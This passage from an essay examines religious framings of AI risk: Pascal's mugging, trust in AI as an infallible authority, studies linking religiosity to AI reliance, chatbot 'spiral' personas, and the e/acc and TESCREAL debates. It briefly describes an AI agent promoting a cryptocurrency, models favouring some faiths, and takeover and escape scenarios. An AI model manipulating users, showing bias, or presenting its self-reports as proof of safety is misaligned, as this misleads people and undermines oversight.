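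Pascal could reply that bigger promises deserve less trust. Early in the dialogue, he says he would believe a promise of 20,000 livres much less readily than a promise of 100. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, finds it interesting that the mugger doesn't object. If trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

### A worked example

Suppose that an act costs 1 unit of value and has a one in a trillion chance of earning a reward of 10²⁰ units from some future machine. The expected gain is

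10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ − 1 ≈ 10⁸

Suppose an act requires giving up one unit for a chance at a reward of 10²⁰ units, and its expected gain is 10⁸ units. If strong evidence against the machine then cuts the probability of the reward a thousandfold, the expected gain is still about 10⁵. The probability would have to fall below one in 10²⁰ before the act stopped looking worthwhile, and anyone who wanted to defend the act could add a few zeros to the reward. Evidence can therefore change the estimate with practically no effect on the decision.

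A cap on value removes the conclusion. If nothing can be worth more than 10⁹ units, the sum becomes

10⁻¹² × 10⁹ − 1 = −0.999

and the act loses nearly all of its cost. But caps have awkward consequences of their own. If one unit were one human life, a person with this cap would see no difference between saving a billion people and saving all eight billion.

A second machine also removes the conclusion, if it is equally likely and would take away 10²⁰ units for the same act. The two prospects cancel, leaving only the loss of 1 unit. But if the probabilities differ by more than one part in a hundred million, the difference outweighs that loss and determines the decision. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that tiny differences between tiny probabilities would dominate an AI's decisions. Nobody can compare the probabilities of two imaginary machines that precisely, which seems a good reason to leave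 both out of the decision.

### Whether warnings about AI take this form

Critics say that vast future populations play the same role in warnings about existential risk as heaven does in religion. They mainly criticize longtermism, the L in TESCREAL, which holds that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority.

Some published arguments do look like this. In 2013 Bostrom took 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative estimate and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. By the same calculation, a reduction a thousand times smaller would still be worth 100,000 lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses such reasoning in a new version of the mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks another drinker for a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that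 an everyday act will affect it, rather than on magic.

People who warn about AI risk reply that they are not talking about tiny chances. Even Ord's estimate of 10 percent is far from tiny. Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) makes the general point that a large payoff does not mean the probability is small. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* likewise criticizes people for applying the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability.

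If the risk from AI is as high as estimates like Ord's, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill the eight billion people now alive, and a safety programme would lower it to 9 percent. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. Capping value at eight billion lives would not change this result, and evidence about the programme's effectiveness would matter again. If the reduction turned out to be a thousand times smaller, the programme would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and a government that could save a million by spending the same money on medicine should do that instead. The same reasoning applies to ordinary precautions such as installing sprinklers.

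Unlike a government, a single donor or researcher has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if the danger is large. The EA Forum compares her to a voter, who is very unlikely to decide an election but is hardly the victim of a Pascal's mugging. The comparison is fair as long as many small efforts add up, as votes always do, but a thousand researchers who follow the same mistaken idea may achieve nothing.

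Critics can also ask where the 10 percent comes from, since no record of past disasters supports it. If the figure has no good grounds, the insurance argument fails too, but for lack of evidence rather than because it is a wager. Someone who cannot defend the figure may be tempted to say that even a tiny chance of extinction would be enough, which replaces the insurance argument with Pascal's. Yudkowsky has advised people who work on existential risk not to argue this way, because it makes them insensitive to the facts.

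## Treating AI as an authority that cannot be wrong

People can also become insensitive to the facts by trusting a machine to supply them. This can happen even without a superintelligence. If a doctor or a minister believes an existing system has godlike knowledge and stops checking its answers, its mistakes may go unnoticed until they cause harm.

### From apparent omniscience to unquestioned decisions

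Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that people may come to see an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as infallible even if they never worship it. He compares its abilities with the traditional attributes of God. Enormous computing power resembles omnipotence, access to most of the world's data resembles omniscience, and a presence on every connected device resembles omnipresence. No computer could literally have these attributes, but for Uyar's purposes it is enough that people think it comes close. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

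1. The machine solves a problem that people could not, such as a famine or a war.
2. Its success convinces people that it is always right, so they give it more power, and further successes strengthen the conviction.
3. Citizens accept its decisions without evaluating them.
4. Politicians leave the hard moral choices to it, which spares them the responsibility.
5. People lose the habit of thinking critically, and eventually lose control of their own affairs.

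Uyar imagines that a machine with a long record of preventing wars names 100 people who must be killed "for the greater good of future generations". He fears that people would support the killings because they assume the machine knows something they don't. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". It resembles a theocracy because nobody can explain the commands, and a technocracy because scientific experts pass them on.

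Uyar ran no experiment or survey to support this argument, and many of his parallels come from mythology. He also says he is not predicting extinction, but a permanent loss of human control over human affairs could still be an existential catastrophe.

His most down-to-earth example is a one-dollar pocket calculator, which nobody checks after multiplying two five-digit numbers. People have good reason to trust it because anyone can work out the right answer and compare, which isn't possible when the question is which 100 people should die.

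The second step is where trust can outrun the evidence. Suppose a machine makes mistakes at random at a rate q. The chance that it gets n checked decisions right in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A system with an error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 decisions in a row right. So 300 flawless decisions only begin to rule out that error rate, at which a system that decides a million cases a year would get 10,000 of them wrong. The record also stops growing when people stop checking. If the machine makes another million decisions without any complaints, its users may take this as further proof, but only 300 decisions have been checked. And those 300 are little evidence about the next decision if they were about crop yields and the next one is about killing people.

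Uyar proposes teaching critical thinking, making AI systems transparent and preventing any company from monopolising the technology, though he doubts that these measures would be enough. Preventing a monopoly would let people compare one system's answers with another's.

### Whether thinking about God makes people accept AI

Uyar's argument suggests that people will transfer their reverence for gods to machines. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) tested a related idea in eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. The researchers prompted a random half to think about God. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* (Fuqua School of Business) describes one experiment that had people write about what God meant to them and another that played music evocative of God in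 a dental clinic's waiting room. The researchers then measured how willing people were to consider recommendations from an AI rather than a human, on matters ranging from food and films to mutual funds and dental procedures.

Participants who had been thinking about God relied less on human recommenders and were more open to AI, but they did not become devoted to it. Cutright said that the usual preference for humans weakened to "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations".

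The proposed explanation, quite different from Uyar's, is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and makes human advice less appealing. The researchers also considered whether AI benefits from seeming as mysterious as God, but found no support for this. Data from 21 countries on 53,563 people's use of automated financial advisers fitted the experimental results. But people in religious and secular countries differ in many other ways, so these data are weaker evidence about cause than the experiments.

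Other researchers then failed to replicate the effect. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four and reports that the effect was not statistically different from zero. Even a correlation of 0.03 would explain less than a tenth of one percent (0.03² = 0.0009) of the differences in people's reliance on AI.

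Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why the published effects had not recurred. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggested that how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI might explain the difference. But an effect that disappears when people are a little careless or already have opinions about AI is unlikely to explain much about how the public treats chatbots. A Japanese preprint, *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, did find that thinking about God made people feel smaller, which supports the first step of the explanation.

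The weak results are mildly reassuring, because Cutright had suggested that businesses could use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" to make customers more open to AI recommendations.

### Moral advice from chatbots

Religious people may turn to AI for moral advice more often than others do. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

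Religious participants sought moral advice more often from chatbots, but also from 13 other sources, none of them religious or artificial. This general habit of seeking advice accounted for more of the link between religiosity and consulting chatbots than the belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities did. The shares were about 70 and 20 percent in the first survey, and about 45 and 23 percent in the second. Seeing chatbots as humanlike and deferring to authority in general explained none of the rest. These figures describe statistical associations at one point in time, so they cannot establish causation.

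The difference between the two routes matters for safety. A woman who asks her sister, a colleague and a chatbot can compare three opinions, and she may notice if the chatbot's is odd. Someone who asks a chatbot because he considers it an authority may not ask anyone else. A lack of advisers does not seem to drive religious people to chatbots, since the second survey found a stronger link among people with easier access to other advisers.

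*God or the machine* (2026) linked higher religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI, in research that included 411 religious Americans. It examined beliefs such as an aversion to "playing God" as possible reasons. But a person who disapproves of AI in general may still ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother.

Most people do not start out revering AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated their preference for advice on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human), and the average was about 63. They leaned towards AI on only one of ten topics, technology and software. PsyPost's *Remarkable study examines the impact of real life robot preachers* reports that people who watched a robot preach gave 26 percent of their payment to the religious institution, while those who watched a human gave 44 percent.

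*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethics, came closer to Uyar's imagined case because the machine advised on decisions that involved deaths. Participants often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. Uyar could reply that this machine, unlike the imagined one, had not ended any wars.

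People can become less cautious when an AI seems to understand them. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants gave their own answer before receiving contrary advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer 24.2 percent of the time if researchers had presented the AI neutrally and 32.3 percent of the time if researchers had presented it as socially intelligent. When the advice was right, the socially intelligent presentation raised the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer from 26.3 to 39.4 percent. The study found no reliable sign that this presentation made people better at telling good advice from bad.

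Individual users may be unable to see some faults however carefully they read. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user tell 20 language models that he was drawn from one faith or worldview to another. They covered every ordered pair of 14, including atheism and agnosticism, and used another model to score each reply from 1, for strong discouragement, to 7, for strong encouragement. Their measure of uneven treatment was

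(1/R) × Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

where R is the number of religions, Jᵣ is the average score for joining religion r and Lᵣ is the average score for leaving it. If a model's replies average 5 for joining and 3 for leaving, that religion contributes a difference of 2.

Every model treated some faiths differently from others. On average, they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs and were less favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. No model openly urged anyone to convert, and Israelsen and colleagues do not claim that all the differences are bias, since some religions do not seek new members. But a Catholic who asks about atheism sees only one polite, reasonable answer, and she would have to pose as an atheist drawn to Catholicism to find out whether the model favours one over the other.

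### Belief that grows out of conversations

Some people do more than ask AI for advice. Followers of Robotheism, an online movement, already regard AI as divine. In 2025, users of several chatbots posted conversations full of references to spirals, recursion and awakening, and observers called the recurring characters in them "spiral" personas. Some users became convinced that they had awakened a mind. Unlike followers of Theta Noir, who had to imagine their deity, these believers can talk with the AI they believe in.

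A year earlier, Singler and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan had described how such exchanges come about. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses two conversations that Shanahan held in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic. One ran to 43,000 words and was mostly about consciousness. In the other, which was wilder, the model played Maitreya, the future Buddha.

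A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the conversation so far. Shanahan and Singler compare this to role play. The model continues the dialogue in the voice of some character, and each new message from the user shapes that character further. Its training data contain scriptures, New Age writing, science fiction and decades of talk about the singularity, which give it plenty of material for playing the part of a machine prophet.

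Users may shape a model's replies more than they realise. When Shanahan marked his messages as whispers, the model whispered back until he stopped. After he suggested a cup of tea, its later replies included sips of it, and after he introduced Maitreya, it began calling itself by that name. He was steering the model on purpose, but a lonely or hopeful person can do the same by accident. Asking "Are you really in there?" can prompt the model to play the kind of character who would answer yes.

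Some of the resulting claims cannot be literally true. The models of early 2024 did no computing between messages, so a chatbot that claimed to have spent the night thinking about its user would have been wrong. These models also could not carry information from one conversation to another. Newer systems can draw on earlier chats, which may make a persona seem more like one continuous being.

Shanahan and Singler leave open whether a language model has a mind, though they see little reason to take the model's own claims to consciousness seriously. People who know how the technology works can still believe such claims. In 2022, for example, a Google engineer became convinced that his company's AI had come to life.

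Spiritualists in the nineteenth century needed a medium to contact the dead, whereas anyone with internet access can now talk to what the paper calls a nonhuman other. This removes the intermediaries between a believer and a revelation. Some were frauds, but a priest or a sceptical congregation could also tell someone that the voice he had heard was probably not God's.

### Religious conviction and illness

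News reports about such beliefs often confuse religious belief with mental illness. Psychiatrists do not generally call a belief a delusion just because it is religious or unusual. They consider whether others in the person's community share it, how rigidly the person holds it against clear evidence, and how it affects their life. A woman who thinks a spirit speaks through her chatbot may discuss this with friends, admit that she could be wrong, and go to work as usual. A man who has stopped sleeping because he believes a chatbot has chosen him for a secret mission needs medical help, whatever is true about AI. Some people will have both a sincere faith and a mental illness.

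Chatbots may make it harder to tell validation from delusion. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions and found a tension it described as "validation versus delusion". Users valued chatbots because they were always available and did not judge. Those qualities can comfort a grieving person, but they can do harm if she needs a friend to contradict her. Other Reddit users sometimes supplied the missing judgment by challenging what people posted.

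No one yet knows how common such beliefs are. Huang and colleagues warn that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users, and their study was not designed to measure prevalence. A post is evidence of one person's belief, and even a thousand copies of it may still come from a small group.

### Taking a machine's word about itself

People who have reorganised their lives around a chatbot already accept that AI can influence human beings, a risk that officials preoccupied with power grids and weapons may have missed. Shanahan and Singler describe an AI agent called Terminal of Truths, whose developer had trained it on material from mystical conversations between chatbots. The agent announced on social media that it would write a joke deity into existence. An anonymous user then created a cryptocurrency named after the deity, the agent endorsed it, and in little more than a week the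 market valued it at over $500 million. The agent did not need to be superintelligent to have this effect, though it did depend on human speculators.

Some people in these circles also hope to make future AI kind by publishing stories about kind AI, which developers may then include in training data. Researchers could test whether this works by training similar models with and without such stories, but believers who treat the present model's kindness as a revelation have no reason to run the test.

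The trouble begins when they use a chatbot's statements as evidence about its own safety. Bayes' theorem gives the weight of such a statement as a ratio:

P(it claims to be kind | it is kind) / P(it claims to be kind | it is not)

If a system would make the claim whether or not it is dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the claim should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Role play pushes the ratio towards 1, because a user who hopes for a benevolent spirit can get a system to play one whatever its underlying tendencies. But a believer may see the same words as the strongest possible evidence, because they think the system is the one being that ought to know.

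A user can check in a few minutes whether the kind spirit she sees in an AI comes from her own expectations. She opens a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and writes as someone who expects the machine to be cold and hostile. If the kind spirit disappears, her expectations were probably supplying much of it. If it remains, she has learned a little about how the system was trained to talk, but not what it would do with real power.

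## What enthusiasts and warners agree on, and what their agreement proves

What an AI system says about itself is poor evidence of whether superintelligence is coming, so anyone who wants to know has to ask people. The most vocal are enthusiasts and warners. Although they are bitter opponents, both groups expect superintelligence, and an outsider might conclude from their agreement that it is probably coming.

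Juries reason this way when two witnesses who dislike each other tell the same story. Their agreement is strong evidence if each saw the events, but very little evidence if one heard the story from the other.

### The common ground

Ozy Brennan belongs to the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan lists what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, has in common with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants to speed it up. Both assume that human minds are not special or unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that AI is one of the technologies that will most shape that future. Both also think that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem oddly united to a medieval peasant because both believe that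 citizens should elect their leaders.

Many warners are keen on technology in general. Someone on Twitter asked whether there was a word for a person who wanted to accelerate everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, answered "doomer". Émile Torres's Truthdig essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts this exchange. It also quotes Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, saying that he is an accelerationist about everything except building a human-level AI.

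### Effective accelerationism in its own words

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc (*Tech Strikes Back*, The New Atlantis). Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI company. That July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's principles from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

The enthusiasts start from the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy and turn it into entropy. On their reading, life exists because it does this well, and intelligence developed because it helps living things find more energy. They also see companies and states as larger organisms doing the same, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They argue that regulators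 cannot steer anything so chaotic, and that attempts to do so reduce the variety that adaptation needs. They conclude that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards a "technocapital singularity".

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* openly describes the movement as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Its argument depends heavily on that faith. Torres objects that England's theory is highly speculative and that England never applied it to economics. Even if the universe favours whatever burns the most energy, it doesn't follow that people ought to help. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

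Beff Jezos and bayeslord also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. They take this as a reason to let markets experiment freely. But selection raises the average by replacing the less fit. If machines outcompete people for energy, average fitness rises as people become scarcer, so the theorem can hold whether or not the outcome is good for people.

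### Safety, delay and human survival

The camps differ most on whether superintelligence would be safe. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", which is far below Toby Ord's estimate and further still below Yudkowsky's.

They also differ on delay. Warners want governments to pause or ban the most dangerous research until someone knows how to make it safe. Accelerationists think that regulation would fail and that waiting would also harm people. In his manifesto, quoted in VICE's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto*, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder.

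If a dangerous AGI appeared, most accelerationists would want a thousand good ones to fight it. This is a real safety proposal, and it might work against a single rogue system. It works less well if developers train all thousand by similar methods, because a flaw in the method could appear in all of them. It also assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking, which isn't true of engineered diseases, for example.

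The third disagreement is about who should be around afterwards. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and an early e/acc website declared no affinity for biological humans. Torres replies that prominent longtermists are not attached to biology either. Ord has written that keeping humanity as it is forever might squander its potential, and Bostrom has said that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature could itself be an existential catastrophe.

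The camps still differ considerably. Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Yudkowsky would be glad to see people become digital if they survived the change. The *Notes* compare the arrival of a new kind of intelligence to an evolutionary fork, and in most forks the older species does not share in the newer one's success.

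Warners also worry that the successors might feel nothing. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if machines without consciousness replace humanity. Beff Jezos and bayeslord value consciousness too, but think nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called this "one central crux". The *Notes* give no evidence that conscious intelligences will win, and chess programs already beat every human player although few people think the programs are conscious.

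### A family dispute

Torres grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and became a transhumanist who wrote alongside some of the movement's leading figures. They now call themself an "ardent apostate". In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to people merging with machines and redesigning galaxies. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

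At its strongest, Gebru and Torres's thesis is about more than resemblance. It has a historical part, which is that these movements grew out of one another, shared members and donors, and set off the race to build AGI. Every leading AI company, on Torres's account, has ties to them. Gebru and Torres also trace the ideals behind the race further back, to eugenics, in the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. (DAIR is Gebru's research institute.)

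Torres also argues that both camps want to maximise something. For Verdon it is the energy that civilisation uses, and for longtermists it is value, such as the total amount of pleasant experience. In practice, both goals lead to expansion into space. Verdon wants to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. An appendix to Ord's *The Precipice* adds a fourth level for the whole accessible universe, at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. That is more than 10³³ times the roughly 1.2 × 10¹³ watts humanity uses now.

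Torres concludes that accelerationists and warners are having a family dispute within one secular religion. It promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and perhaps resurrection for those who have their bodies frozen. On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put the two camps an inch apart, and both about three feet from researchers who study the harm AI does now. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise compares the camps to denominations that "really want to convert us all". Torres thinks even the best outcome of the AGI race would push our species aside and eliminate it.

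Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history, and many warners would agree with it. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose. A system that is supposed to do everything has no defined set of uses to test, so nobody can say when they have tested it enough.

### Brennan's and Lazar's objections

Brennan thinks it dishonest to group Andreessen with people like Yudkowsky. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many AI safety advocates expect AI that could either kill everyone or dismantle the asteroid belt to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, where immortal people would live without scarcity. "That seems like an important disagreement to me", Brennan told Religion News Service.

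Andreessen's own words are less clear than this. In his 2023 manifesto, quoted in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, he wrote that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff", and nobody talked about the internet in quite those terms. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023) reports that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. That may have been a joke at Torres's expense, and a manifesto is a kind of advertisement, so it is hard to tell from either what he really expects.

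On either reading, an outsider can't treat Andreessen and Yudkowsky as two independent sources on superintelligence. If Brennan is right, Andreessen is predicting a very useful technology, not superintelligence. If Torres is right, Andreessen is predicting superintelligence, but his prediction comes from the same family of ideas as Yudkowsky's.

Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan denies that philosophy explains much of the quarrel between Torres and longtermists. Whatever they think about future generations, people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. But Brennan doesn't deny the family resemblance, and said that "The thing Lutherans hate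 the most is a different kind of Lutheran".

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He blamed the lack of serious academic engagement with it on Gebru and Torres's habit of attacking critics on social media. Torres answered that the idea is new and spreading, and that some anger is appropriate towards a movement they consider dangerous and often racist.

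Lazar makes a good point about history. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about machines escaping human control in the 1960s, decades before the Extropians started their email list. As Brennan also notes, many people who build AI have never heard of the seven movements. An engineer who improves chips because her employer sells them contributes to the AI race without belonging to any of these movements.

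Writing in The Immanent Frame, the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns finds a weakness in the argument from eugenics. She points out that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and that statistics developed through and alongside it, so the association is too widespread to discredit AI in particular. She also thinks the phrase "secular religion" should direct scholars to the places where people are promising a better age, rather than serve as a "gotcha".

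Ancestry can't settle whether a belief about machines is true. It is relevant, though, to how many separate people thought of it.

### People who reject the premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, belong to neither camp. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be enormous but to take decades, because companies first have to turn an invention into products and other organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. A hospital with a program that reads scans better than its doctors still has to test it, insure it and decide who is responsible when it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control throughout, and they would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than plan around a superintelligence.

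Rapid progress on tests doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mainly about how quickly people put inventions to use. The argument would be hard to defend if organisations began handing over important decisions to AI within months, or if a system did serious damage before anyone had chosen to rely on it. Their view also suggests that the usual division into enthusiasts and warners is incomplete. If Andreessen really expects AI to have an effect like the internet's, his forecast is closer to theirs than to Yudkowsky's.

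Other critics think the shared premise is convenient. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer over the technology industry's old impulses. A blog post with the same title reproduces a passage in which she argues that both take for granted that an all-powerful AGI is "just around the corner". In her view, people busy imagining paperclips or miracle cures pay less attention to badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists whose rights are eroding.

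White may be right about attention, but present and future harms can both be real, just as a city with polluted water can also be in an earthquake zone.

In the harshest version of this charge, taz describes prophecies of an AI apocalypse as mostly marketing, meant to show off how much the technology can do. A machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. taz adds that such talk distracts from disappointing results, citing an MIT study of July 2025 in which 95 percent of the companies surveyed made no additional profit from generative AI.

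This explanation could plausibly apply to a chief executive raising money, but the article gives no evidence of anyone's intentions. It also doesn't fit the warners who have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to close the laboratories, so he is unlikely to be promoting them. Poor profits in 2025 are also weak evidence about what later systems will be able to do.

The charge is still a good reason to discount what executives say. A warning that a company head would give whether or not it was true is as uninformative as a chatbot's claim to be kind. But the charge doesn't make extinction any less likely, so readers have to judge that risk from other evidence.

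### Where the two sides part ways

Researchers can partly measure whether the quarrel is about doctrine or evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews many AI researchers and technology executives, both hopeful and fearful.

The researchers used language models to break each guest's opinion down into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker seemed to rely on but had not stated. The models also sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and produced the final version.

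On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

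If speakers disagreed about every type of premise equally often, the two columns below would match. Definitions make up the small remainder in each.

| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. He imagines personal AI assistants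 that block a hostile AI's attempts at persuasion as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more.

These results support Brennan's view that the disagreement is largely about how the world works, at least among Fridman's guests. Believers can also disagree about forecasts, as Christians have about when Christ will return. But engineers can study parts of LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute, such as whether safety measures on present systems improve as fast as the systems do.

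The method has weaknesses. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5 percent of the premises about values. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but they checked only how the models extracted the arguments, not how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues find some outside support in an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months and came little closer to agreement. That project also traced the experts' differences mainly to forecasts and causal models.

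The study also shows that not all optimists believe in superintelligence. Ten speakers were optimistic because they saw no credible path to it in the near term, so the optimists can't all be counted as agreeing that it is coming.

### Two witnesses or one

Bayes' theorem shows how much a second witness adds. Let H be the claim that people will build a superintelligence within a few decades, and let A and B be the enthusiasts' and the warners' statements that they will. Then

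odds of H after both = odds before × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)]

Suppose each camp would make the statement with a probability of 60 percent if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. Each statement alone then triples the odds. If the camps are independent, the two statements together raise the odds ninefold. If one camp only repeats the other, it would make the statement whether or not it were true, so the repetition adds no evidence and the odds only triple. An outsider who started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at 69 percent if the camps were independent and 43 percent if one repeated the other.

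Most real witnesses are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the second camp repeats the first and a 50 percent chance that it judges for itself. The last factor becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33

The outsider's odds rise about fourfold, to a probability of 50 percent. Even moderate copying removes most of the evidence the second witness would have added.

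The two camps have borrowed a good deal from each other and from earlier thinkers. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) took its name from effective altruism in order to mock it, and Verdon named his company Extropic after the Extropians' favourite word. When Giulio Prisco of the Turing Church read about e/acc, he recognised the old Extropian spirit in it. Yudkowsky began as an accelerationist. Both camps also inherited the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, so citing him as a third source would not add independent evidence.

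The *Notes* do have some sources of their own, including England's physics and the work of Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist philosopher who regarded capitalism as a form of intelligence. An independent argument for superintelligence would be useful, but this one includes no date and no account of how anyone would build the machine. Today both camps can also watch AI systems improve, which gives them better grounds than they had in the 1990s. But they are mostly watching the same systems, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

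The hostility between enthusiasts and warners doesn't make their agreement about AI's power more independent. They have opposite interests when it comes to danger, so Shear's admission that a human-level AI might be catastrophic carries some weight because he calls himself a techno-optimist. But both sides have an interest in presenting AI as powerful, since accelerationists need that to attract investors and warners need it to justify their warnings.

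The 60 and 20 percent figures also have a problem. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible joins neither camp, so the two camps would agree that it is possible even if it were not. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that it is possible. Better evidence would be how many well-informed people join either camp, and why. Narayanan, Kapoor and the ten doubtful podcast guests belong in that count as well.

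The two camps' agreement is therefore much closer to the testimony of one witness than of two. The outsider should multiply the odds by a number closer to three than to nine, and by less than three if the individual statements are as predictable as they seem. This is no reason to think superintelligence is unlikely, because the arguments for it may be good even if few people first thought of them. A computer scientist who had dismissed the idea for years and changed her mind after studying how the systems behave would be a more useful witness than another member of either camp. The outsider could also ask to see her test results.

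## Whether a likeness to religion discredits a warning

Critics who think talk about superintelligence resembles religion often see no need to look at test results. Some think the resemblance alone is reason enough to dismiss the warnings. Others add the much better argument that people have predicted the end of the world for two thousand years and have been wrong every time.

### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

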